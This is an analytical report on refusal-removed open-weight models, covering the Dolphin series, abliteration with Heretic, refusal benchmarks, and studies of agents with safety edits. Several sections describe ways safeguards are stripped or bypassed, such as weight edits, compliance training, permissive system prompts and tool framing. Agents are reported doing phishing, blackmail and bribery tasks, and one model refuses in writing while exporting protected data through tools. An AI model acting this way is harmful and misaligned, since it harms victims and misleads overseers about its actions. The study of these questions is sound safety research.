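Hartford later asked GPT-4 to rebut the essay and published the reply as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. The reply's first objection is that the essay neglects the risk of misuse. Hartford thought both sides had some validity but added that "my argument is stronger and, of course, correct."

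People who own a copy of a model have a good claim to change it. Ownership is a weaker defence of publishing the changed copy, because publishing also gives it to people who couldn't have made it themselves. Users can be held responsible only if someone finds out what they did, which is harder when the model runs on private hardware. Hartford concedes part of this, calling it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions.

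A second argument is that refusals block legitimate work. Novelists need to write about murderers, adults may want erotic role-play, and wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one. The point about novelists holds as well now as it did in 2023. But Hartford was writing about models that only answered questions, and the distinction between knowing and doing is weaker for agents, because an agent asked to break into a network may do it.

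Hartford also argues that ChatGPT's training reflects American popular culture and a progressive political outlook, and that every group deserves a model with its own values. His essay includes no measurements of this bias. One reader commented that refusals are easy to spot but biased answers aren't, so whoever filters out biased answers may introduce a different bias. This is a fair objection to filtering opinions, but it doesn't apply to removing plain refusals.

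The last argument is "composability", the idea that people who want their own rules need a model without rules to build on. OpenRouter's *Dolphin Llama 3 70B* (2024) describes a later Dolphin model as needing "an external alignment layer for ethical use". The argument's weakness is that whoever runs the model can choose not to add one.

### How filtering differs from editing the weights

Abliteration removes refusals that a model has already learned, whereas Hartford's original method trains a base model on data that leaves them out. That requires a full dataset and a training run, which took about 26 hours on four data-centre chips for Hartford's smallest WizardLM model. Abliteration, by contrast, costs a few dollars even for a much larger model.

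A training dataset can leave out refusals without containing much harmful material. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 answers from each of ten datasets and searched them for 227 refusal phrases. The seven ordinary datasets averaged 58 refusals, about 12% of the sampled answers, and the one dataset labelled as de-aligned had none. An AI classifier marked 2 of the de-aligned dataset's answers as toxic, compared with an average of 15 in the ordinary datasets.

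Fine-tuning also changes more than refusals, because the model learns from everything in the examples, including their tone, facts and mistakes. The model card for *Ornith 1.0 9B*, an abliterated model, gives this as a reason to edit weights instead. Dolphin's developers say that weight editing makes a model less intelligent. Both groups are promoting their own method, but both criticisms have some support. In Young's tests, some edits did almost no damage but one ruined a model's coding, and a Dolphin fine-tune has also had large losses.

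With the refusals gone, much of a Dolphin model's behaviour depends on the system prompt. The model card for the 2025 release tells operators "You decide the alignment", and suggests using the system prompt to set a character, a mood or rules. An operator can therefore tell a Dolphin agent to decline certain tasks, but whether it does depends on how reliably the model follows instructions, and anyone who controls the harness can delete the rule.

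### From Dolphin 1.0 to the Venice Edition

A grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for Dolphin 1.0. The first models were based on Llama and Mistral, and later ones on Mixtral, Yi, Phi and Qwen, according to LLM Reference's *Dolphin Models by Cognitive Computations*. Hartford's group, Cognitive Computations, has since become Quixi AI, and the Dolphin models now appear under a separate name, dphn.

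Dolphin 3.0 followed in early 2025. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* presents it as a general-purpose local model for coding, mathematics, agents and function calling (tool use). Its training data included a public collection of function-calling examples. The company had also changed its sales pitch since 2023 and now aimed it at businesses, warning that vendors of closed models can retire a version that customers rely on, change its instructions without notice and read customers' queries.

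A larger version, Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 R1 Mistral 24B*, learned to reason before answering from 800,000 examples of written reasoning.

The Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition came out in June 2025. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that Venice.ai, a company selling access to AI models, commissioned it from Hartford. It was made using both fine-tuning and orthogonalisation, the change to the weights used in abliteration. Unlike the WizardLM versions, it started from a model that Mistral AI had already trained as an assistant, so there were refusals to remove.

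According to dphn's *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, the goal was to make the most uncensored version of Mistral's model, and Venice made the result the default for all its users. Hartford conceded in the 2023 essay that popular chatbots should resist dangerous questions, which is hard to reconcile with making this model the default on a public website. The weights are public, so people can also run the model without Venice.

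### Reinforcement learning in the later models

The developers have since moved away from relying on filtered examples. They built Dolphin X1 405B from Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 had made by training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model as an assistant. The Dolphin team's *Dolphin X1 405B* reports that fine-tuning alone got the model to answer harmful requests only about 60% of the time. A second stage of training taught it to prefer compliant answers to refusals and raised compliance to 100% on RefusalBench, a test from the AI company Nous Research. At 4 bits per parameter, a model this size needs about 200 GB of memory, so few people can run it at home.

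For Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano, a much smaller model, the Dolphin team used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training rewards the better ones. *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano* explains that fine-tuning on compliant answers "isn't enough", because models already associate being an assistant with being harmless. The developers trace this association to internet text, in which people often refuse, hedge or moralise. During training, models found ways to avoid both refusing and answering, such as producing gibberish or padding.

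Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo 3 point to chat training instead. The two accounts concern different models, and the Dolphin team offers no experiment to test its explanation.

Venice Uncensored 1.2, a newer model from the same partnership, uses Mistral Small 3.2 and also relies on reinforcement learning instead of editing weights, according to TAO Daily's *OpenAI's Worst Nightmare Just Shipped using Bittensor*, a promotional article on a cryptocurrency site. Another release, dphn's *Venice Role Play Uncensored*, is the Venice Edition with further training for fiction and games.

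### How often Dolphin models refuse

The most widely quoted figure is the Venice Edition's refusal rate of 2.2%. OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025) compares it with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o mini, but doesn't describe the test. 10a Labs attributes the 2.2% to Venice itself.

Outside measurements come from two academic papers, *SORRY-Bench* (2024) and *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), and from hobbyists who ran Heretic, the abliteration tool, on models that were already uncensored and published refusal counts for the originals. Such counts appear in Featherless' *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition-heretic-2* (2025) and, for two small Dolphin 3.0 models, in *Heretic-Dolphin3.0-Qwen2.5-3b* (2026) and *Heretic-Dolphin3.0-Qwen2.5-1.5B* (2026).

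| Model | Who reported the figure | Requests refused or not fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin 2.2.1 Mistral 7B | *SORRY-Bench* | Under 10% |
| Dolphin 3.0 Qwen 2.5 3B | *Turning the Spell Around* | 50% |
| Dolphin 3.0 Qwen 2.5 3B | A Heretic user | 47 of 100 |
| Dolphin 3.0 Qwen 2.5 1.5B | A Heretic user | 18 of 100 |
| Venice Edition | Venice.ai | 2.2% |
| Venice Edition | A Heretic user | 10 of 100 |
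| Dolphin X1 405B | The Dolphin team | 0% |
| Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano | The Dolphin team | 0% |
| Venice Uncensored 1.2 | Its makers | 0 of more than 4,000 |

The tests use different prompts, so the rows aren't directly comparable. In two separate tests, the 3-billion-parameter Dolphin 3.0 declined about half of the harmful requests, even though it is sold as uncensored. The Venice Edition refused 10 of 100 requests, which is consistent with a true refusal rate of roughly 5% to 17% on that set of prompts. After a further edit with Heretic, it refused 6, but the difference could be due to chance.

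The system prompt may explain some of the gap between what the developers report and what outsiders report. The developers published the system prompts they used to make some of their models as compliant as possible, and someone who leaves out such a prompt may see more refusals. For comparison, 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

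Low refusal rates can also come largely from the starting model. In *SORRY-Bench*, Mistral AI's own 7-billion-parameter chat model fulfilled over 90% of unsafe requests without a safety prompt, about as many as the Dolphin version. *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano*, Iambackup's copy of the Dolphin team's model card, reports that an earlier Trinity model already answered 77.11% of the test prompts. Tulu 3 405B answered only 16.27%, so making it fully compliant was a much bigger change.

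*Turning the Spell Around* also tried to restore refusals with a small edit to the weights that amplifies a safety direction, roughly the reverse of abliteration. The edit raised safe responses from 50% to 86% in the 3-billion-parameter Dolphin and to 100% in the 8-billion-parameter one, while average scores on ability tests changed by no more than 0.2%. The fine-tuning had evidently left the models with some internal signal of harm, as in the models Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The result also supports Hartford's idea of composable alignment, since an operator can easily add safety to an uncensored model, though only if the operator chooses to.

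### General ability and tool use

Dolphin's makers have published few test results that show how much ability a model loses in their training. The Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B card still has "TBD" under its own evaluations, though it includes scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The model scored 76.21 on IFEval, which tests whether it follows precise instructions, such as those on length and format. It scored 22.13 on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam across many subjects, and 4.36 on graduate-level science questions.

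The leaderboard rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns 0. With four options, guessing gets 25% right, so a score of 4.36 means 25 + 0.0436 × 75, or about 28% correct. The model followed instructions fairly well but did only slightly better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. The card gives no scores for the original Llama model, so it doesn't show whether Dolphin's training helped or hurt.

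Before training the 405-billion-parameter model, the Dolphin team tried a similar process on a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. In the clearest comparison with a starting model, the result scored about 20% lower than the original on benchmarks, which the team doesn't name. In response, the team included more ordinary instruction data when training the larger model, but it reports only that model's refusal results and testers' favourable impressions of it in general chat.

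dphn reports that *Dolphin Xgen RL*, a reinforcement-learning experiment, scored 95.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems but only 25.99% on IFEval. Such a model could solve a hard equation and still be a poor agent, because a harness needs replies in an exact format. Without the starting model's scores, it isn't clear whether the Dolphin training caused the weakness.

The Venice Edition can handle short tasks. A user who made a compressed copy, *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition W8A8*, found that the original solved 92.8% of 250 grade-school mathematics problems. But its underlying model dates from January 2025, so newer open models have an advantage over it that is unrelated to refusals.

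Developers of current small models publish tool-use scores. JetBrains' *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares Mellum2 with other models of 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. One version of that test covers tool calls over several turns of conversation, and a later version adds web search and memory. The Dolphin model cards report no score on either version, even though the series has advertised function calling since 2024 and, by 10a Labs' count, underlies 30% of the applications built on uncensored models. Featherless' *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition* (2025) lists tool calling as "supported", which means that the model can request a tool but doesn't show how often it picks the right one.

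## Llama 3.1 agents with refusals removed, and what small models can do now

The makers of uncensored models rarely publish scores for tool use, but outside researchers have tested models with their refusals removed as agents. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024), Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale removed refusals from two of Meta's open-weight models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, then gave them tools and harmful tasks. The edited models completed nearly all the tasks. The unmodified models also completed most of them, even though they had refused every one in chat.

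### Mail, wallet and file tools

The harness ran the model in a simple loop, and after each tool call the model wrote down what the result meant for its plan. The model could send email and read a mailbox, send cryptocurrency and check its balance, and work with files. These tools were simulated, so no real money moved and any replies to its emails were scripted. The model also had real web search and a real text-only browser.

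The 28 harmful tasks included phishing, blackmail, bribery, harassment and buying drugs. The 24 harmless tasks, such as checking a fact or donating to a charity, measured competence.

For some tasks, the software checked the simulated world afterwards, for example to see whether a bribe had reached the official's wallet. For others, it searched the agent's final answer for a known string, such as a password stored in the files. For a third group, the only evidence of success was the agent's own report. The researchers counted refusals only in the final output, so they could have missed an agent that objected partway through.

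| Model | Harmful tasks completed (of 28) | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, unmodified | 18 | 7 | 21 |
| 70B, refusals removed | 26 | 0 | 19 |
| 8B, unmodified | 18 | 3 | 22 |
| 8B, refusals removed | 26 | 0 | 19 |

A figure caption in the paper is probably wrong. It describes the unmodified 8B model as refusing most of the harmful tasks, but the appendix table, the source of the numbers above, lists only 3 refusals. The count of 18 completed tasks also appears in the main text.

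Only 3 of the unmodified 8B model's 10 failures were refusals, yet the edit eliminated 8. The edit probably didn't make the model more skilful, since its score on harmless tasks fell. Some of the other failures may have been half-hearted attempts that didn't count as refusals, and some of the improvement may be luck.

### How far to trust 28 tasks

The percentages are rough because there were so few tasks. If the 28 tasks were a random sample of similar ones, completing 18 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 46% to 79%, and completing 26 with about 77% to 98%. Removing refusals therefore probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The edited models completed two or three fewer harmless tasks than the originals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

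Letting agents score some of their own work is a bigger problem, because they can score a failure as a success. Removing refusals might make this more likely, since Fafuła's abliterated models expressed less doubt about their decisions. Lermen and colleagues name self-evaluation as something to improve.

The tasks were also easy: an agent could pass many of them with a search and an email or two, and an email counted even if it wouldn't have fooled anyone. Because the replies were scripted, the experiment couldn't measure persuasion, which is most of the work in a real fraud. The results show that the agents would attempt the tasks and could use simple tools, but they are weak evidence that either model could have carried out a crime.

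The comparison with chat also has a weakness, because the wording changed along with the tools. The researchers asked for advice on how to carry out each task in chat, but instructed the agents to do it. Every run also began with a system prompt that told the model it could do anything and had no rules to follow. The unmodified models still refused all 28 requests in chat, but the prompt may have had more effect once they had tools.

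### Refusals with tools and without them

The agents with refusals removed completed 26 harmful tasks, 8 more than the unmodified models, whose refusals did not fully carry over from chat to tool use. Anyone who gave the ordinary model some tools and a permissive system prompt could already have done most of what the modified agents did.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, is a much larger test. It has 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and cybercrime, and each task requires two to eight different simulated tools. Scores come mostly from fixed checks, such as whether the agent called the right functions in the right order, with partial credit for unfinished work. An AI judge decides only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. Each task also has a harmless version, which helps researchers tell whether a model that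 fails the harmful one is unwilling or unable to do it.

Some models hardly refused at all. Mistral Large 2, for example, refused 1.1% of the harmful tasks and scored 82.2%. Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote chat-only versions of many of the tasks and found that models refused these more often. GPT-4o refused 73% in chat and 50% with tools, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% in chat and 88.6% with tools.

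In *AgentHarm*, the unmodified Llama 8B model refused 93.9% of the harmful tasks and the 70B model 70.5%, compared with 11% and 25% in the earlier table from Lermen and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and system prompts. The standard *AgentHarm* prompt tells the model to use all the tools it needs, but doesn't tell it to ignore rules. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a short instruction to refuse malicious requests, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 49% to 83%. A permissive prompt could plausibly lower refusals to a similar degree.

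A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave *AgentHarm* tasks to eight unmodified open-weight models and changed the set-up in stages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused in an ordinary chat, when the tools were visible but it was told to answer in prose, and when it was told to use the tools.

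| Model | Chat | Tools visible, answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Adding a system prompt about being an agent, but no tools, made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, and fell further when the models were told to act. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing nearly everything to refusing about one request in ten, which is close to what Lermen and colleagues found.

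Part of the drop may come from the scoring. In chat, an AI judge decided whether the model had complied. With tools, Rodríguez and colleagues looked for a call to one of the functions the task needed, the first of which is sometimes only a web search. A model that searched and then refused to go further could count as complying. This difference in scoring can't easily explain the results in the middle column, though, where the models were told to answer in prose.

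*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested the effect with 1,040 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair had the same harmful aim, but one stated it directly and the other presented it as a series of tool operations.

| Unmodified model | Refused when stated directly | Refused as tool operations |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
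| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

The effect depended on the type of harm. Models often complied with requests involving fraud or discrimination, because each step can look like routine office work. They still refused most requests for hate speech, where the harm is in the text itself, so splitting up the task doesn't hide it.

The effect can be small in closed models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that tool use raised the rate of failed refusals by only about four percentage points across five closed models that handle both images and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the smallest drop in the ICML paper. Developers of closed models may have trained them more thoroughly for tool use, but these experiments used different requests, so they can't show whether this explains the small effect.

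How much abliteration reduces an agent's refusals therefore depends on the model and the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had few refusals left to remove when it was instructed to act. Gemma 4 12B and gpt-oss-20b still refused more than three quarters of the requests in the same test, so abliteration could reduce their refusals much more. Someone running an agent locally can also keep changing the system prompt and the harness to make refusals as rare as possible. A high refusal rate under a developer's recommended prompt is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent would refuse that person's requests.

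### Why a model refuses in words and then acts

The models still seem to recognise harm when they have tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that separated harmful requests from harmless ones in chat, then tested it on requests made with tools, where it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In chat, the models often refused even when the harm signal was weak, but with tools they tended to comply until it passed a much higher threshold. The gap between chat and tools was widest for the requests that the models represented as least harmful.

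The refusals that remained when models had tools were also easier to remove. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, then gradually deleted a refusal direction from the model. It generally stopped refusing with tools before it stopped refusing in chat. This fits the 2024 result, in which an edit based on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts removed every recorded refusal from the Llama agents.

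Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavior Beyond Text* that the refusal direction is only part of the explanation. They tested five open-weight models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on work in finance, healthcare, education and law. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, mainly because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

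In four of the five models, the activation along the refusal direction was weaker when tools were present. Gupta and colleagues restored it to its level in chat, which prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but usually because the model stopped calling tools altogether. In Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B, deleting the direction increased refusals in chat, although abliteration is supposed to reduce them. Only one of the five directions passed the check that Arditi and colleagues use to screen out edits that disturb harmless answers, so the experiment may have used poor directions.

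A model can also refuse a request in writing while carrying it out with its tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models, some closed and some open-weight, with simulated tools for handling sensitive records. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then declined the request in their written answer. In one case, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while it was requesting and exporting the data. This still happened when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised. Many of the requests used jailbreak techniques, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But counting refusals from an agent's final message, as Lermen and colleagues did, can mistake a completed action for a refusal.

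### What small open models can do in 2026

In 2024, lack of skill limited Llama agents even when they didn't refuse. On the harmless *AgentHarm* tasks, the 8B model scored 43% and the 70B model 44%, while GPT-4o scored 90%. Part of the gap arose because the Llama models often wrote tool calls in a format the harness couldn't parse, a problem that removing refusals doesn't fix.

Small models have improved greatly since then. Qwen, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen 3.8 27B in August 2026 with the scores below, in per cent. Muse Glimmer is a small open-weight model from Meta, and Claude Opus 4.6 is a leading closed model from early 2026. None of the four models had its refusals removed.

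| Test | Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen 3.8 27B | Muse Glimmer 30B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (jobs at a command line) | 63.4 | 73.0 | 51.7 | 78.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 53.5 | 61.7 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 63.9 | 84.3 | 65.9 | 72.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (programming) | 13.3 | 42.2 | – | – |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.8 | 33.4 | – | – |

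A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 17 GB at about 4.9 bits per parameter, so it fits on a high-end gaming card or a laptop with plenty of memory. Qwen ran its programming tests with room for about 256,000 tokens, which needs much more memory, and doesn't report scores for a 4-bit version. The model will probably perform somewhat worse on a laptop than it did in those tests.

DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* points out that the scores come from Alibaba itself, including those for its competitor Meta. The comparison with Claude on SWE-bench Pro is also uneven, because Alibaba corrected faulty tasks before testing the other models but used the officially reported score for Claude.

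Independent results suggest that the progress is real but the table overstates how capable small models are. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) measured an earlier model of the same size, Qwen 3.5 27B, at 43.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. That is already useful, but far below the 73.0% that Alibaba reports for the model two versions later. Size matters less than it used to. According to Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 59.3% on the previous version of the test, compared with 52.5% for a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters.

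Qwen 3.8 27B does less well on a newer kind of task. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tested agents on reading and changing the weights of other language models, which few developers are likely to have trained their models to do. Qwen scored 7.5, about the same as the smallest closed models in the test, Claude Haiku 5.5 (8.9) and GPT-6 Luna (6.8). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.6. Those two models are newer than Opus 4.6, so some of the gap reflects recent progress in closed models, but a user with an unusual task should still expect much less from Qwen than its Terminal-Bench score implies.

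Models with about 8 billion parameters run on far more machines but remain much weaker. *Terminal-World* (2026) reports scores of 13.5% and 15.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for two models of this size trained specifically for command-line work. An agent built on either model would fail about six in seven of those tasks, whether or not its refusals had been removed.

None of these tests included a model with its refusals removed. One edited copy of Qwen 3.8 27B lost almost no ability on Young's short tests, so it would probably also keep most of the original's skill as an agent.

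### How far one graphics card is behind the frontier

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2025 that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500. If that lag still holds, someone with such a card in December 2026 can run a model about as good as the best closed models from between December 2025 and June 2026. By Qwen's own figures, its August model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 from early in the year, which fits this estimate.

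The lag may be longer for agents. The estimate uses data that end in August 2025 and relies heavily on exam questions and people's preferences between chatbot answers. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

Epoch AI put the average lag for open-weight models of any size at four months between January and May 2026. Some of those models need data-centre hardware, so the shorter lag doesn't apply to someone with a laptop. *How far behind are open models*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. The public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The private ones might overstate it slightly, because some testers use hosting companies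 that may run open models at reduced quality.

At a 2026 conference, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 by late 2027, according to a write-up by the organiser, AI Engineer. Osman called the forecast conservative. It assumes a smaller, more efficient future model, because GLM-5.2 is far too large for the card's 32 GB of memory.

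## Who builds on refusal-removed models, and what hosting sites do about it

People who want a refusal-removed model rarely have to make one. Thousands are available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, and programmers share software that uses them on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. 10a Labs surveyed both sites in a September 2026 study covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The most common models had 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. Models that small can run on an ordinary laptop but, judging by tests of unmodified models of about that size, are too weak for most command-line work.

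### Counting the models

The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories, each of which holds the files and description for one project. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates into five classes:

| Class | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original refusal-removed model | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy | 8,164 |
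| Merge | 547 |
| Dataset for removing safeguards | 178 |
| False positive | 5,367 |

A compressed copy is someone else's model, quantised and repackaged for local runners. There were, on average, 2.4 compressed copies for each original. A merge blends the weights of a refusal-removed model with those of another model, often to add a skill such as reasoning.

GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand. The false positives, 30.3% of the candidates, are search results that GPT-5 rejected, so they don't measure its error rate. The totals can also count the same weights more than once, because several repositories can hold them.

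The missing check matters more for the applications. 10a Labs started with 44,705 candidate repositories on GitHub and narrowed them to 1,643 applications. If the process wrongly accepted 1% of the repositories that didn't qualify, about 430 of the 1,643 would be mistakes. The process will also have missed some real applications, because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query.

Two studies from 2025 found similar totals using other methods. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories by keyword. One keyword, "roleplay", also matches models tuned for fiction without having their refusals removed, so the total may be too high. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 models by mapping which models and datasets people had built from which others. For example, it classified a model as probably uncensored if a developer had trained it on a dataset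 full of harmful answers. All 84 models that the researchers sampled were uncensored, so the true share among the 11,598 is probably above 95%.

That check is much better than anything in the other two studies, but this study's definition is broader. It covers any model without proper safeguards, including Mistral 7B v0.1, a base model with more than 19 million downloads that never had refusals to remove. All three studies put the number of repositories at roughly ten thousand, but their definitions differ, so the totals can't show how fast the number has grown.

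Ten thousand is a small part of Hugging Face, which had over 2 million models in September 2025. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the whole set, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model, the unmodified Qwen 2.5 7B. One user may download the same model several times, so these figures don't show how many people use the models. Models from five accounts made up 60.6% of the set's downloads. The paper's abstract attributes that share to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts, but the results section shows it was only five.

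Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models. The journal version, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), reports that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The 74.1% that 10a Labs quotes comes from the earlier draft. A label such as "uncensored" is therefore a fairly good but imperfect sign that a model will comply with unsafe requests.

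### What the applications do

10a Labs counted a GitHub repository as an application if it used, recommended or defaulted to a refusal-removed model. General chatbots made up 37% of the 1,643 applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. Another 92, about 6%, were for erotic role-play or stories, and nine were dedicated malware generators.

The study separately classified the applications by intent, labelling 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious by design and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. "Ambiguous" therefore covers every application that wasn't openly malicious, from programs for searching one's own documents offline to tools for probing networks. The study has no figure for plainly harmless applications.

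The "malicious" category is also broad. It covers hacking, fraud and malware, as well as content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include some of the erotic role-play. Even if all 266 cybersecurity tools and malware generators were malicious, the other 145 of the 411 malicious applications would have some other purpose, so the 25% is not the share built for breaking into computers.

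Most of these projects seem to have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, an average of seven each. One developer's hacking assistant had 201 stars and the same developer's malware generator had 25. Both used Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral, an older Dolphin model. 10a Labs points out that the developer hadn't modified the model further. The malicious part was the software around it, meaning the prompts, tools and interface.

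Only 109 applications used models from huihui-ai, the publisher of the edited models in Fafuła's experiment, but those applications were popular, with 4,264 stars, more than a third of the total. Many of the prominent applications were Chinese-language chat programs.

GitHub data also leave out people who use a refusal-removed model without handling any code. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention Telegram, where a user can message a bot. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* examined 188 AI applications on the web and identified 52 that ran on uncensored models. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. The same study found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots on sale.

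### Agents and exposed Ollama servers

10a Labs sorted the applications by purpose and didn't count how many are agents. An application's category doesn't show whether it is one. A cybersecurity tool might run scans and choose what to try next by itself, or it might only answer questions about scanning. Document software may put every file through the same fixed steps, leaving the model nothing to decide.

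SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, an early-2026 survey with the internet-scanning company Censys, comes closest to counting tool use. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Some owners open it to the internet, and anyone who finds the server can then use its models at the owner's expense. In 293 days of scanning, the survey found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries. Most of the servers appeared only briefly, and about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

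Just over 48% of the servers, or about 84,000, advertised support for tool calling. This setting means that a model can request tools, but its owner may not have connected any, so many of these servers may only ever have produced text. The figure shows how widely people have installed models that could drive an agent. SentinelLABS goes too far in taking it as a sign that the owners had connected their servers to other software.

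The survey provides even less information about removed refusals. At least 201 servers, about 0.1%, used a standard system prompt telling the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound, since it could only see prompts that the servers exposed. The figure isn't a count of refusal-removed models, because those models don't need such a prompt and owners can also use it with unmodified ones. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, but the published figures don't separate edited versions from originals. The servers are also an unusual sample, because they belong to people who changed the default setting.

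Neither survey counts refusal-removed agents. Many more people could probably run one than do. An abliterated copy of a tool-calling model can normally still request tools, so anyone who already uses such a copy as a chatbot mainly needs a harness.

### Heretic, Ollama and the growth in applications

Until November 2025, abliteration took some programming and a working knowledge of a model's internals. That month Heretic, the tool in several of Young's tests, reduced it to one command. The number of original refusal-removed models published per month rose from about 89 over the previous 22 months to about 338 over the next four and a half. The number of accounts that had ever published one grew from about 640 to at least 1,055.

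Heretic seems to account for most of the increase. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, people made about 183 models a month with Heretic and 155 by other methods. That 155 is well above the earlier 89, which suggests that interest was growing anyway, but some of the 155 may be Heretic models, because 21% of all originals carry no sign of how they were made.

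Programmers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before Heretic existed, so the larger supply of models from Heretic can't have caused the initial acceleration.

10a Labs attributes this to the maturing of Ollama, which runs models and has an online registry from which a program can fetch a model by name, already packaged for an ordinary computer. The documentation of 43% of the applications mentions Ollama, while 14% refer to a direct download from Hugging Face. The Dolphin models are in the registry, and 499 applications (30% of the total) use them, more than four times as many as use huihui-ai's. This fits the idea that programmers choose whichever model is easiest to add to their applications.

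Dolphin and huihui-ai are hard to compare fairly because Dolphin is older and better known, and its creator's 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face also give it an advantage in supply. There is good evidence that Heretic didn't start the rise in applications, but much weaker evidence that Ollama did. Open-weight models improved during 2025, and AI coding tools made it quicker to write and publish any kind of application, so both could also have contributed. The study has no comparison group to separate these causes from Ollama's effect. One could count the applications that run unmodified models through Ollama over the same months. If they multiplied just as fast, the growth would be part of a general boom in local AI rather than a sign of special demand for models that don't refuse.

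### Hugging Face's policy and the October removal

Hugging Face's rules on hacking depend largely on what an upload is for. The policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A general-purpose model without refusals can help with both attacks on systems and malicious code, but its maker can say it wasn't designed for either.

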